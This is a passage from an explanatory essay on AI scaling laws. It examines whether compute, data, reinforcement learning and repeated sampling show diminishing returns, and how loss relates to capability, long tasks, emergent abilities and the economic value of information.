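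They illustrated this with a simulation in which 10 of 1,000 possible features mattered. To reach the same accuracy, a learner that knew which features mattered needed 15 observations, the lasso needed 175, and ordinary regression on all 1,000 features needed 1,500. The lasso still had to compute with all 1,000 features, so it saved much more data than computation.

This is a reasonable explanation of why flexible models take so much compute, but it isn't a lower bound on the compute needed for learning. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so language models don't need more parameters than examples. The power of four also depends on the measure of error. A later version of the paper extends the argument to cross-entropy, on the grounds that averages of smooth losses converge as 1/√n. But in classical theory, the excess cross-entropy of a fitted model is d/(2n), which halves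 when the data double. With that rate, the same reasoning gives k² instead of k⁴.

### Forecasts from published models

Thompson and colleagues then measured how error was related to compute in published models, using 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and named-entity recognition. In 2022 Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues revised *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* with data from about 1,500 papers. The table gives the power p for which compute grows as (1/error)^p, and the exponent used in scaling laws is 1/p.

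| Benchmark | Power, 2020 | Compute to halve the error | Power, 2022 | Compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (image classification) | 9 | 500 times | 12.5 | 5,800 times |
| SQuAD (question answering) | 7.7 | 200 times | 10.5 | 1,400 times |
| COCO (object detection) | about 50 | 10¹⁵ times | 16 | 66,000 times |
| CoNLL (names in text) | about 50 | 10¹⁵ times | 37 | 10¹¹ times |

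All of these are well above the theoretical value of 4. Thompson and colleagues treated 4 as a lower bound, so they saw the gap as a sign that much more efficient methods might be possible. Their pessimism about existing methods therefore came from the measurements rather than from estimation theory.

They also extrapolated the trends, and the forecast for object detection failed within two years. In 2020 the best error on COCO was 46.7%, and they projected that training a model to reach 30% would cost about 10¹⁵ dollars. By 2022 the best error had fallen to 38.7%. A fiftieth-power law implies that this improvement should have taken about 12,000 times the compute, but their tables show no increase in compute. They revised the projected cost of reaching 30% to about a million dollars, a billion times less than before.

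The forecast for ImageNet held up better. The error rate on ImageNet fell from 11.5% to 9.0%, which should have taken about nine times as much compute under the 2020 law. The tables round compute to the nearest power of ten and give the same figure for both years, so they are too coarse to test this prediction well. The projected cost of reaching 5% error fell from 100 billion dollars to one billion.

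Forecasts for the most ambitious targets may be meaningless. Thompson and colleagues fitted power laws with no error floor. In 2020 they projected that reaching 1% error on ImageNet would cost 10²⁰ dollars, and in 2022 they projected 10¹⁶. If more than 1% of the benchmark's labels are wrong or ambiguous, no model can reliably reach that error, however much is spent.

### Branwen's objection and the revision

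Branwen objected in July 2020 that the paper had used published results and ignored a whole literature of controlled experiments, in which researchers train one design at many sizes. Published models may differ in architecture, training data and tuning as well as in compute, so the slope of a line through their results doesn't isolate the effect of extra compute.

In the revised paper, Thompson and colleagues argue that the controlled experiments can be too optimistic. If a model became useless when trained with one fewer operation, its error would fall enormously with a tiny increase in compute, but only because the smaller version was so bad. They suspect that something similar happened with NASNet, a family of image classifiers in which compute grew only as the power 5.3. If that trend had continued, a NASNet with the compute of one of the largest vision models would have had an error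 of 6.85%, more than two percentage points better than the best model of the time.

That warning about extending a line beyond the models that produced it is fair, but it applies equally to their own lines, as COCO shows. The two methods also measure different things. A controlled experiment estimates what a developer gains by scaling up one recipe, while a regression across papers also includes improvements in methods that coincided with growing budgets. When Thompson and colleagues allowed for a steady improvement over time, their estimate for ImageNet rose from 12.1 to 15.5, so compute alone improved performance less than the simple trend suggested.

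### Deriving the compute exponent

With controlled experiments, we can replace the premise about parameters with a measurement. In Chinchilla's formula, the excess loss is A/N^α + B/D^β. Dividing both terms by k takes k^(1/α) times the parameters and k^(1/β) times the tokens. Training takes about 6ND operations, so compute grows as k to the power 1/α + 1/β. The scaling exponent for compute is the reciprocal of that power:

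$$\frac{1}{\frac1\alpha+\frac1\beta}=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

We also need to check that shrinking both terms together is the cheapest approach. For a fixed amount of compute, making the model 1% larger means training on about 1% fewer tokens. The first term falls by about α% and the second rises by about β%. The best model size is where these changes cancel out:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^\alpha}=\beta\,\frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

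At the best size, the two terms therefore have the same ratio whatever the budget, so they do shrink together.

The fourth-power law is the special case in which both exponents are 1/2. The table compares it with other cases:

| Assumption | Parameters needed to halve the error or excess loss | Examples needed | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, excess loss falls as 1/n | no change | 2 times | 2 times |
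| Fixed model, error falls as 1/√n | no change | 4 times | 4 times |
| Thompson and colleagues' argument | 4 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| Liu and Gore's exponents of 1/3 | 8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Published Chinchilla constants | 7.7 times | 12 times | 91 times |

Estimation theory is relevant only to the number of examples. The number of parameters depends on how closely a model of a given size can approximate the pattern in the data, which is the subject of a separate field, approximation theory. We multiply the two to estimate compute because in dense networks every token passes through every parameter. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters. If that share shrank as models grew, compute would rise more slowly than in the table.

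### When optimisation is the bottleneck

Even the number of examples may depend on something other than estimation, as in a linear model like those Bahri and colleagues analysed. Suppose each of its independent features has a true weight of 1, and the ith feature has variance i^(−1.5). If the model has learned only the first K weights, its squared error is the total variance of the remaining features, about 2/√K.

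Three things limit K:

- *Model size*: a model with N weights can't use more than N features.
- *Data*: D examples without noise are enough to determine about D weights.
- *Optimisation*: gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight at a speed proportional to the variance of its feature. The ith weight therefore takes about i^1.5 steps to learn, and t steps are enough for about t^(2/3) weights.

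Suppose each step uses one new example, and ignore constant factors. After a million steps, the model has seen enough data to determine a million weights, but it has learned only 10,000 of them. More examples help only because each one comes with another training step. Halving the error takes four times as many weights, eight times as many steps and 32 times the compute. If data were the only limit, halving the error would take only four times as many examples.

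A learner could use less data by solving for the K = 10,000 weights exactly. It would need about 10,000 examples instead of a million, but elimination takes about K³ operations, or 10¹². Gradient descent takes about 10¹⁰, a hundredth as many, because each of its million steps adjusts 10,000 weights.

Better training methods can change the exponent in models like this one. In the example, the error falls as t^(−1/3) if the features are fixed. The exponent rises from 1/3 to 1/2 under Bordelon and colleagues' formula for networks that strengthen useful features as they train. Halving the error then takes four times the steps instead of eight, and 16 times the compute instead of 32, even though the data contain no more information.

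### Trying the same problem many times

Developers also use compute after training, for example by letting a model attempt the same problem many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Pass@N is the average of this chance over a set of problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured it for Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). On a set of puzzles called BoxNet, the model solved 3.8% on a single attempt and 34.0% within 1,024.

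If every puzzle had a success rate of 3.8%, 100 attempts would solve 98% of them. The actual share solved is much lower because the puzzles differ in difficulty. For two thirds to remain unsolved after 1,024 attempts, at least 47% of them must have success rates below one in a thousand.

The spread of success rates determines how quickly the score rises. Suppose a benchmark has five equal groups of problems, with success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%:

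| Attempts per problem | Share solved at least once | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | |
| 10 | 15% | 13 points |
| 100 | 35% | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 55% | 20 points |
| 10,000 | 75% | 20 points |
| 100,000 | 93% | 18 points |

With each tenfold increase in N, the model mostly solves the next group of problems. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that when N is large, pass@N depends mainly on the problems with success rates of around 1/N.

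Returns per attempt always diminish, because the Nth attempt adds p(1 − p)^(N−1) to the chance of having solved a problem, and this shrinks as N grows. But returns per tenfold increase in attempts can stay steady for a long time, as in the table, if there are similar numbers of problems at every level of difficulty. This follows from elementary probability and doesn't involve estimating an unknown quantity.

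Estimation does matter if nobody can check which attempt is right. A developer might then use voting, which means taking the model's most common answer. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, with its other answers scattered. With 100 attempts, the right answer is more common than that wrong one almost 90% of the time, and with 1,000 it nearly always is. More attempts barely help after that. If the two percentages were reversed, more attempts would make the wrong answer more likely to win. A reliable check, such as running a program's tests, can therefore make more attempts useful long after voting has stopped helping.

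### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

Reinforcement learning uses the results of attempts to change the model itself. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on studying how performance grows with this kind of training, mainly in a model with 8 billion parameters working on mathematics problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

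$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here R is the share of held-out problems the model solves per attempt, R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, C is compute, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B controls how steep the curve is. Their best recipe had a B of about 2 in one set of fits. With B = 2, performance grows like this:

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain | Gain from the last doubling |
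|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 6% | |
| 1/2 | 20% | 14 points |
| 1 | 50% | 30 points |
| 2 | 80% | 30 points |
| 4 | 94% | 14 points |
| 8 | 98% | 4 points |

Gains per doubling of compute first grow, then shrink quickly. Well past the midpoint, each doubling removes about three quarters of the remaining gap. The gap closes far faster than pretraining loss falls, so a run soon has little left to gain.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the model's results followed it closely. But the ceiling applies only to one model, dataset and recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time also raised it, which makes sense because a nearly certain result carries little information. Longer answers raised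 it too, and a larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

All of these runs repeated the same roughly 53,000 problems several times, so the shortage of new problems may also have limited their performance. We can't infer from a flattening curve in this study where reinforcement learning would stop improving performance if developers kept supplying suitable problems.

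It is also hard to tell early on whether a curve will flatten. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and both fits matched the results almost perfectly. They then extended the runs to nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, with steady gains per doubling of compute, while the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

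Repeated sampling may already provide part of the gain from reinforcement learning, so we can't simply add the two returns together. On mathematics problems, Cheng and colleagues usually found that training raised the score for one attempt but lowered the score for 1,024 attempts. The model became more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve, but lost some rare successes. On BoxNet, however, training on mathematics raised both scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% for 1,024 attempts.

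In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two video game environments and rated them with Elo, the chess rating system, which has no upper limit. An agent beat another if it scored higher on the same level. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the rating by about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent rated 241 points above another has four-to-one odds of beating it, or an 80% win rate. A further tenfold increase in compute raises the odds of beating the same opponent to sixteen to one and the win rate to 94%. Each tenfold increase therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor but adds less to the win rate.

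Average game score was much less predictable than Elo. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that such laws exist for every environment. In one of their games, the best model size increased over the full range of compute, but not at every point along it.

### How expensive is further reinforcement learning?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning had almost stopped offering large gains for little extra compute. He compared two of OpenAI's charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME math contest. Using 100 times the compute per question to let the model reason for longer raised its accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The chart for reinforcement learning had half the slope, so the same improvement would take about 10,000 times the training compute. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, supported this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26%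 to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

Ord then used earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step between successive GPT models up to GPT-4, improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times the compute per question. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as compute per question does, matching that step takes a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

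These gains had been affordable because reinforcement learning started with so little compute. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. If both stages cost 100, the same increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. The returns per tenfold increase could be identical, while the returns per additional dollar fall by a factor of about 100. Ord expected that one more tenfold increase might be worthwhile and would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

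Ord's arithmetic about compute is sound, but the slope of the curves is uncertain. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the scale, and the training curves came from one company and one contest. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that scores on training problems kept rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps. It doesn't report how much compute those steps used, so we can't tell from it how much compute each further gain requires.

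The millionfold figure also assumes that a developer scales up reinforcement learning but not pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that this is an inefficient use of a large amount of compute. They trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on puzzles with reinforcement learning, and varied the compute for each stage. Before scores approached their ceiling, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the share of puzzles solved by a fixed amount, which was larger for models pretrained on more games. Models with a lower pretraining loss also scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

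The best results therefore came from spending a lot of compute on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Their fitted law gives shares of about 20% to 28% for models with 50 to 680 million parameters. If the share stays near a quarter, a developer with ten times the budget can spend about ten times as much on each stage, and the extra pretraining makes the extra reinforcement learning more effective. This combination may be more relevant now than when Ord described pretraining as stalled, because OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, but nobody has published a similar experiment at the scale of the largest models.

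## Do shrinking gains in loss mean shrinking gains in capability?

Scaling exponents describe how fast loss falls, but users care about what a language model can do. A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.90 nats might let a model complete tasks it used to fail, or it might make no difference that a user would notice. We need to know how loss relates to capability before we can use a theorem about loss to draw conclusions about capability.

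### The scaling paradox

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss. By the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues measured, compute must then grow as the 20th power of accuracy, parameters as the 13th and data as the 11th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power, but in practice that power is rarely above 3. Ord's puzzle is that scaling is a terrible method by this standard, yet GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each an obvious improvement on the model before.

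Ord thinks better algorithms don't resolve the paradox. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that each year, training compute grew about fourfold and algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these amount to a twelvefold yearly increase in effective compute. But he argues that the better algorithms changed only the constant in the scaling law and left the poor exponent unchanged.

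Ord attributes the fast progress mainly to spending. Companies could raise their spending so quickly because early training runs were tiny compared with what a large firm can afford, so they could fund even a run thousands of times larger than any before it. Such a run could also be a good investment, since the eventual system might replace more than half of human labour. He thinks financial returns could grow more than in proportion to resources, which would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

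But the 20th power depends on how Ord defines accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 nats to 3 doubles accuracy by his definition, but it raises the typical probability the model gives the correct token 20-fold, from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. If we instead define accuracy as the reciprocal of the excess loss, the published Chinchilla constants give roughly the 6.5th power, though none of these scales measures what a model can do. Ord also considers the Chinchilla results worse than a power law because the loss curve bends on logarithmic axes, but irreducible loss alone would produce such a bend.

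### Small errors and long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tests made of short tasks hide much of the benefit of scaling. Suppose a task has t steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then pᵗ. The length of task that a model completes with probability s, which they call its horizon, is

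$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

From one row to the next, accuracy per step rises by 9 percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09, while the horizon grows about tenfold each time. A benchmark made of single steps would show smaller and smaller gains.

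Returns to compute can still diminish despite this compounding. When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so if the error rate falls as compute to the power −a, the horizon grows as compute to the power a. Each doubling of compute then adds more steps than the last, but if a is less than 1, each added unit of compute adds fewer steps than the one before. If the error rate fell in proportion to Chinchilla's excess loss, doubling the horizon would take about 90 times the compute.

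That is too slow to explain the trend Sinha and colleagues cite, in which the horizon on software tasks doubled every seven months. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that trend requires an exponent of about 0.5, three times the exponent for excess loss. Either errors on these tasks fall much faster than excess loss, or something else lengthened the horizon, such as reinforcement learning or an ability to correct mistakes.

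### Do errors compound as the formula assumes?

To measure how errors accumulate, Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. A model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one of the words and has to add that word's number to a running total. They tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

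All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models failed sooner because their accuracy dropped as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant error rate is wrong here. Larger models lasted considerably longer, and the improvement did not appear to shrink with size, but each family had at most four sizes, too few to fit a scaling law.

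To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so some of the drop came from the length of the text. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this problem. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes may be most likely to continue with more mistakes. Larger models had this weakness too.

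Self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon as the formula defines it, because the task has already failed once there is a mistake to imitate. It matters in work where mistakes can be repaired, since one mistake then makes the next more likely. The horizon does shrink if errors become more frequent as the task goes on, even when the model has made no mistakes so far. If the error rate is 0.1% on the first step, 0.2% on the second, and so on, the model completes about 37 steps half the time. Cutting all the error rates tenfold raises this to only about 118, which is 3.2 times as many steps rather than ten times as many.

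Other departures from the formula lengthen the horizon. A model might make no mistakes on 90% of its tasks and err on 10% of the steps in the rest. Its average accuracy per step would be 99%, for which the formula gives a horizon of 69 steps, but it would complete at least 90% of tasks of any length. A model that notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes also gets about ten times as far as one that makes mistakes equally often but repairs none.

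Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did not show self-conditioning. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words leading models of 2025 could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested managed no more than about six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. The formula gives an accuracy per step of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points corresponds to an 18-fold difference in length.

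The result may not apply to real work, where a model has to choose among many actions and there may be several good plans. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

The same formula is central to a dispute about whether large models gain abilities abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters was right 1% of the time, compared with 8% for a model with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

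Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the method of scoring creates most of these jumps. If the loss per token is L, the probability of a correct token is e^(−L), and the probability of getting five tokens right in a row is about e^(−5L). This assumes that errors are independent, which they admit is untrue. Suppose each new generation of models halves the loss on answers that are five tokens long:

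| Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely correct | Gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 0.005% | |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.7% | 0.7 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 8.2% | 7.5 points |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 28.7% | 20.4 points |
| 0.125 | 0.6 | 53.5% | 24.9 points |
| 0.0625 | 0.3 | 73.2% | 19.6 points |

Each generation reduces the loss half as much as the previous one, but the gain in correct answers grows for four generations before it starts to shrink. The number of wrong tokens falls smoothly.

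Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family on two arithmetic tasks. Scores rose sharply when only a perfect answer counted and smoothly when the scoring gave partial credit. Testing with more questions showed that even the small models were slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

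Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for partial credit. Berti and colleagues add that partial credit can be misleading. If the right answer is 9,724 and a model gives 2,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Wei accepts that a smooth score would be valuable if it let researchers predict the jump in perfect answers, but wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

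Scoring doesn't explain every jump. Wei shows that the loss itself has a large kink on one task, transcribing words into phonetic symbols. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Gu and colleagues trained a model on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Below a critical share, the model memorised almost none of the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition was also visible in the loss.

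A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues also describe, may reconcile some of these findings. At each size, the researchers trained more than 200 small models that differed only in their random starting values. Near the critical size, the models split into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not. The share of successful models rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump in performance, even though the chance of success rises gradually.

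Whether ability rises slowly at some levels of loss and quickly at others matters more for returns than whether a jump in ability reflects a new mechanism inside the model. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues found such a pattern on several benchmarks, including one of school mathematics. Scores stayed near the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then rose. The threshold was about the same for models of different sizes. Once loss is below it, a smaller fall in loss can bring a larger gain in ability. But the relation between loss and ability isn't fixed, since Elhady and colleagues found two models with equal perplexity and very different abilities.

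### Capability has no natural unit

Suppose three successive models have accuracies of 90%, 99% and 99.9% per step. The second improvement is a tenth of the first in accuracy. It is ten times the first in the number of consecutive steps a model can complete without error half the time, and about equal to the first in the logarithm of that number. All three scales rank the models in the same order, and we can't tell from the data which one measures capability.

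This problem affects every claim about the shape of progress. If all we require of a scale is that better models score higher, we can stretch or compress it until the same series of models shows accelerating, steady or slowing gains. "Capability has diminishing returns" therefore has no definite meaning until we name a unit that matters for its own sake, such as a step completed or an hour of work done. Even then, a system that can work alone for two hours isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that can work alone for one hour, because the longer jobs may be worth three times as much, or hardly more.

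### When a little information is worth nothing

Economists value information by how much it improves a decision. Suppose a firm believes that a new product has a 70% chance of success. Launching it earns $1 million if it succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, so a launch is worth $400,000 on average. The firm can buy a market test. If the test is right 60% of the time, an unfavourable result lowers the chance of success only to 61%. The firm would launch anyway, so the test is worthless. The test has value only if it is right more than 70% of the time. At 80% it is worth $100,000, and a perfect test is worth $300,000.

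The same can happen with sample size. If the firm interviews customers who are each independently right 60% of the time, the first two interviews are worth nothing, because the firm would launch even after two unfavourable answers. The total value then rises unevenly, to about $20,000 for three interviews, $21,000 for four and $40,000 for five.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind in 1984. Let V(θ) be the value of an amount of information θ, where zero means none. Under their conditions,

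$$V'(0)=0,$$

so the first small amount of information is worth nothing at the margin. If information is ever useful, its value must then have increasing returns over some range. In many problems the reason is that a weak signal justifies only a small change of plan. Suppose a factory's losses grow with the square of the gap between what it produces and what it can sell. A signal of strength θ moves its best output by an amount proportional to θ, and the saving is proportional to θ². Halving the strength of a weak signal therefore quarters its value.

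*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) shows that the result requires both the probabilities of the signals and the best decision to change smoothly as θ rises from zero. The result can fail if the decision-maker starts out indifferent between the options. If the firm had given its product even odds of success, even a test that is right 51% of the time would be worth $10,000.

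The result also depends on how we measure the amount of information. By the square-root law, the strength of the signal from n observations with normally distributed noise grows as √n. If the saving is proportional to the square of the strength, it is proportional to n for small samples, so the first observation has positive value. Chade and Schlee note that the Radner–Stiglitz result does not hold in several well-known models because they measure information by the number of observations.

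Measuring data by the number of observations doesn't guarantee diminishing returns either. Chade and Schlee construct a case in which a decision-maker can choose a project of any size. In one state of the world, profit grows without limit as the project gets larger, and in the other, a project that is too large loses money. The best size grows as evidence for the favourable state accumulates. With normally distributed noise, the expected profit contains a term proportional to eⁿ, where n is the number of observations, so each observation is worth about 2.7 times as much as the one before.

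That example needs unlimited profits, and if utility is bounded, the gains must eventually vanish. Moscarini and Smith's *The Law of Large Demand for Information* (2002) showed that with finitely many actions and states of the world, the value of one more observation eventually falls exponentially, because the chance that it will change the decision becomes tiny. Value can therefore start out flat, rise steeply and level off, even when all observations come from the same source and are equally accurate.

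Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, found a measure that removes the flat start. He measures information by how far it is expected to move the decision-maker's beliefs, for example by the expected fall in entropy, and assumes that the decision-maker gets the most useful information of each amount. The value of information then never has increasing returns. The firm could take a 1% chance of getting a perfect test, which contains 1% as much information as the test and is worth 1% as much, or $3,000. If the decision-maker instead gets the least useful information of each amount, the flat start almost always comes back.

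Training data falls between these extremes, since a developer can choose which text to collect but can't buy a 1% chance of a perfect model. The flat start is plausible where people need a minimum of reliability before they act on an answer. An assistant that is right about a contract 60% of the time may be worth nothing to a lawyer who still has to check every clause. Once it is reliable enough to let the lawyer skip some of that checking, a smaller improvement can be worth more than all the earlier ones. But the theorem concerns only the first small amount of information, so we can't use it to determine whether a system already in use is on the flat start of its curve, the steep middle or the part where it levels off.

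### Is the next task worth more than the last?

Economists have also disagreed about whether data for AI have diminishing returns. Hal Varian, the chief economist at Google, has argued that they do. His paper *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* uses the example of training a computer to label pictures, and for a fixed task like this his conclusion agrees with the classical theorems. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl disagree with Varian in *Radical Markets*, arguing that the value of data can rise because larger datasets make harder and more valuable tasks possible.

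Both views can be right about the same data. Suppose 10,000 pictures are enough to teach a system to detect people, a million to name objects, and 100 million to describe what is happening in a scene. Within each task, accuracy rises quickly and then levels off. If detecting people is worth $1 million and each harder task is worth 200 times as much as the one before, the value per picture is $100, $200 and $400. If each harder task is worth only 50 times as much, the value per picture is $100, $50 and $25. Returns per picture rise only if the value of tasks grows faster than the data they require. Estimation theory helps estimate how much data a task requires, but not how much the task is worth.

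The number of users also matters, because everyone can use the same trained model. An improvement that prevents five errors per thousand answers prevents more errors in total than an earlier one that prevented ten, if the number of answers has tripled in the meantime. Once several companies offer a system that can do a task, however, competition may push the price down towards the cost of running the system, so the developer earns less even though the task is as useful to customers as before.

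Loss can also give rare abilities too little weight. It weights each skill by how often text requires it, but customers may pay most for skills that text rarely requires, such as finding a flaw in a proof. In the earlier Zipf's law example, going from 100,000 to a million examples more than quadrupled the number of learned skills, but the new skills were so rare that the error fell by only 2.6 percentage points. If every skill were worth the same, ten times the data would bring 4.6 times the value, so returns per example would still diminish. For value to grow as fast as the data, the average value of a learned skill would have to increase by a factor of about 2.2 with each tenfold increase in data.

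## What do the loss records of leading models show?

Most of the scaling laws so far come from models trained for research or released openly. Companies rarely publish the losses of their best models. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record since GPT-3.5 to support his proposal that developers pace themselves by agreeing on limits based on loss. Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve.

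### OpenAI's thirteen models

The OpenAI record gives the loss of 13 base models, meaning models that have had pretraining only, on a fixed set of held-out code from the company's own codebase. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*Liberty Times*), in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026), listed the values in the second column, and the other two columns follow from them:

| Model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens | Typical probability of the correct token |
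|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

We can't compare these losses with Chinchilla's 1.94 nats, because they come from different text.

The loss fell very unevenly. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and started improving again with GPT-5.3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain, at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Their first line falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The first line falls by about 0.07 in total, roughly as much as the loss fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up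 of four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

Under standard scaling laws, we would expect yearly reductions in loss to shrink. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the rate given in Ord's essay, and the compute exponent is 0.15, excess loss would fall by 31% a year, so each year's fall would be 69% as large as the previous year's.

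However, both companies plotted loss against date, and a scaling law describes loss as a function of compute. Suppose a company's models all follow one law with an exponent of 0.15. While the company quadruples its compute once a year, its excess loss falls by 19% a year. If it starts quadrupling its compute every three months, its excess loss falls by 56% a year. The chart bends sharply, but returns per doubling of compute haven't changed. A better training method or better data could produce the same bend without extra compute, by lowering the loss at every level of compute. Without the compute figures that Raschka asked for, we can't tell these cases apart. The record does show that pretraining had not reached its floor by 2025.

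### A delayed scale-up

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks public information largely explains the bend. In this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It then had unused computing capacity for several larger runs. The dates are consistent with this, since GPT-6.2 Astra came about five or six months after Spud, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. The commenter isn't certain of this explanation, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

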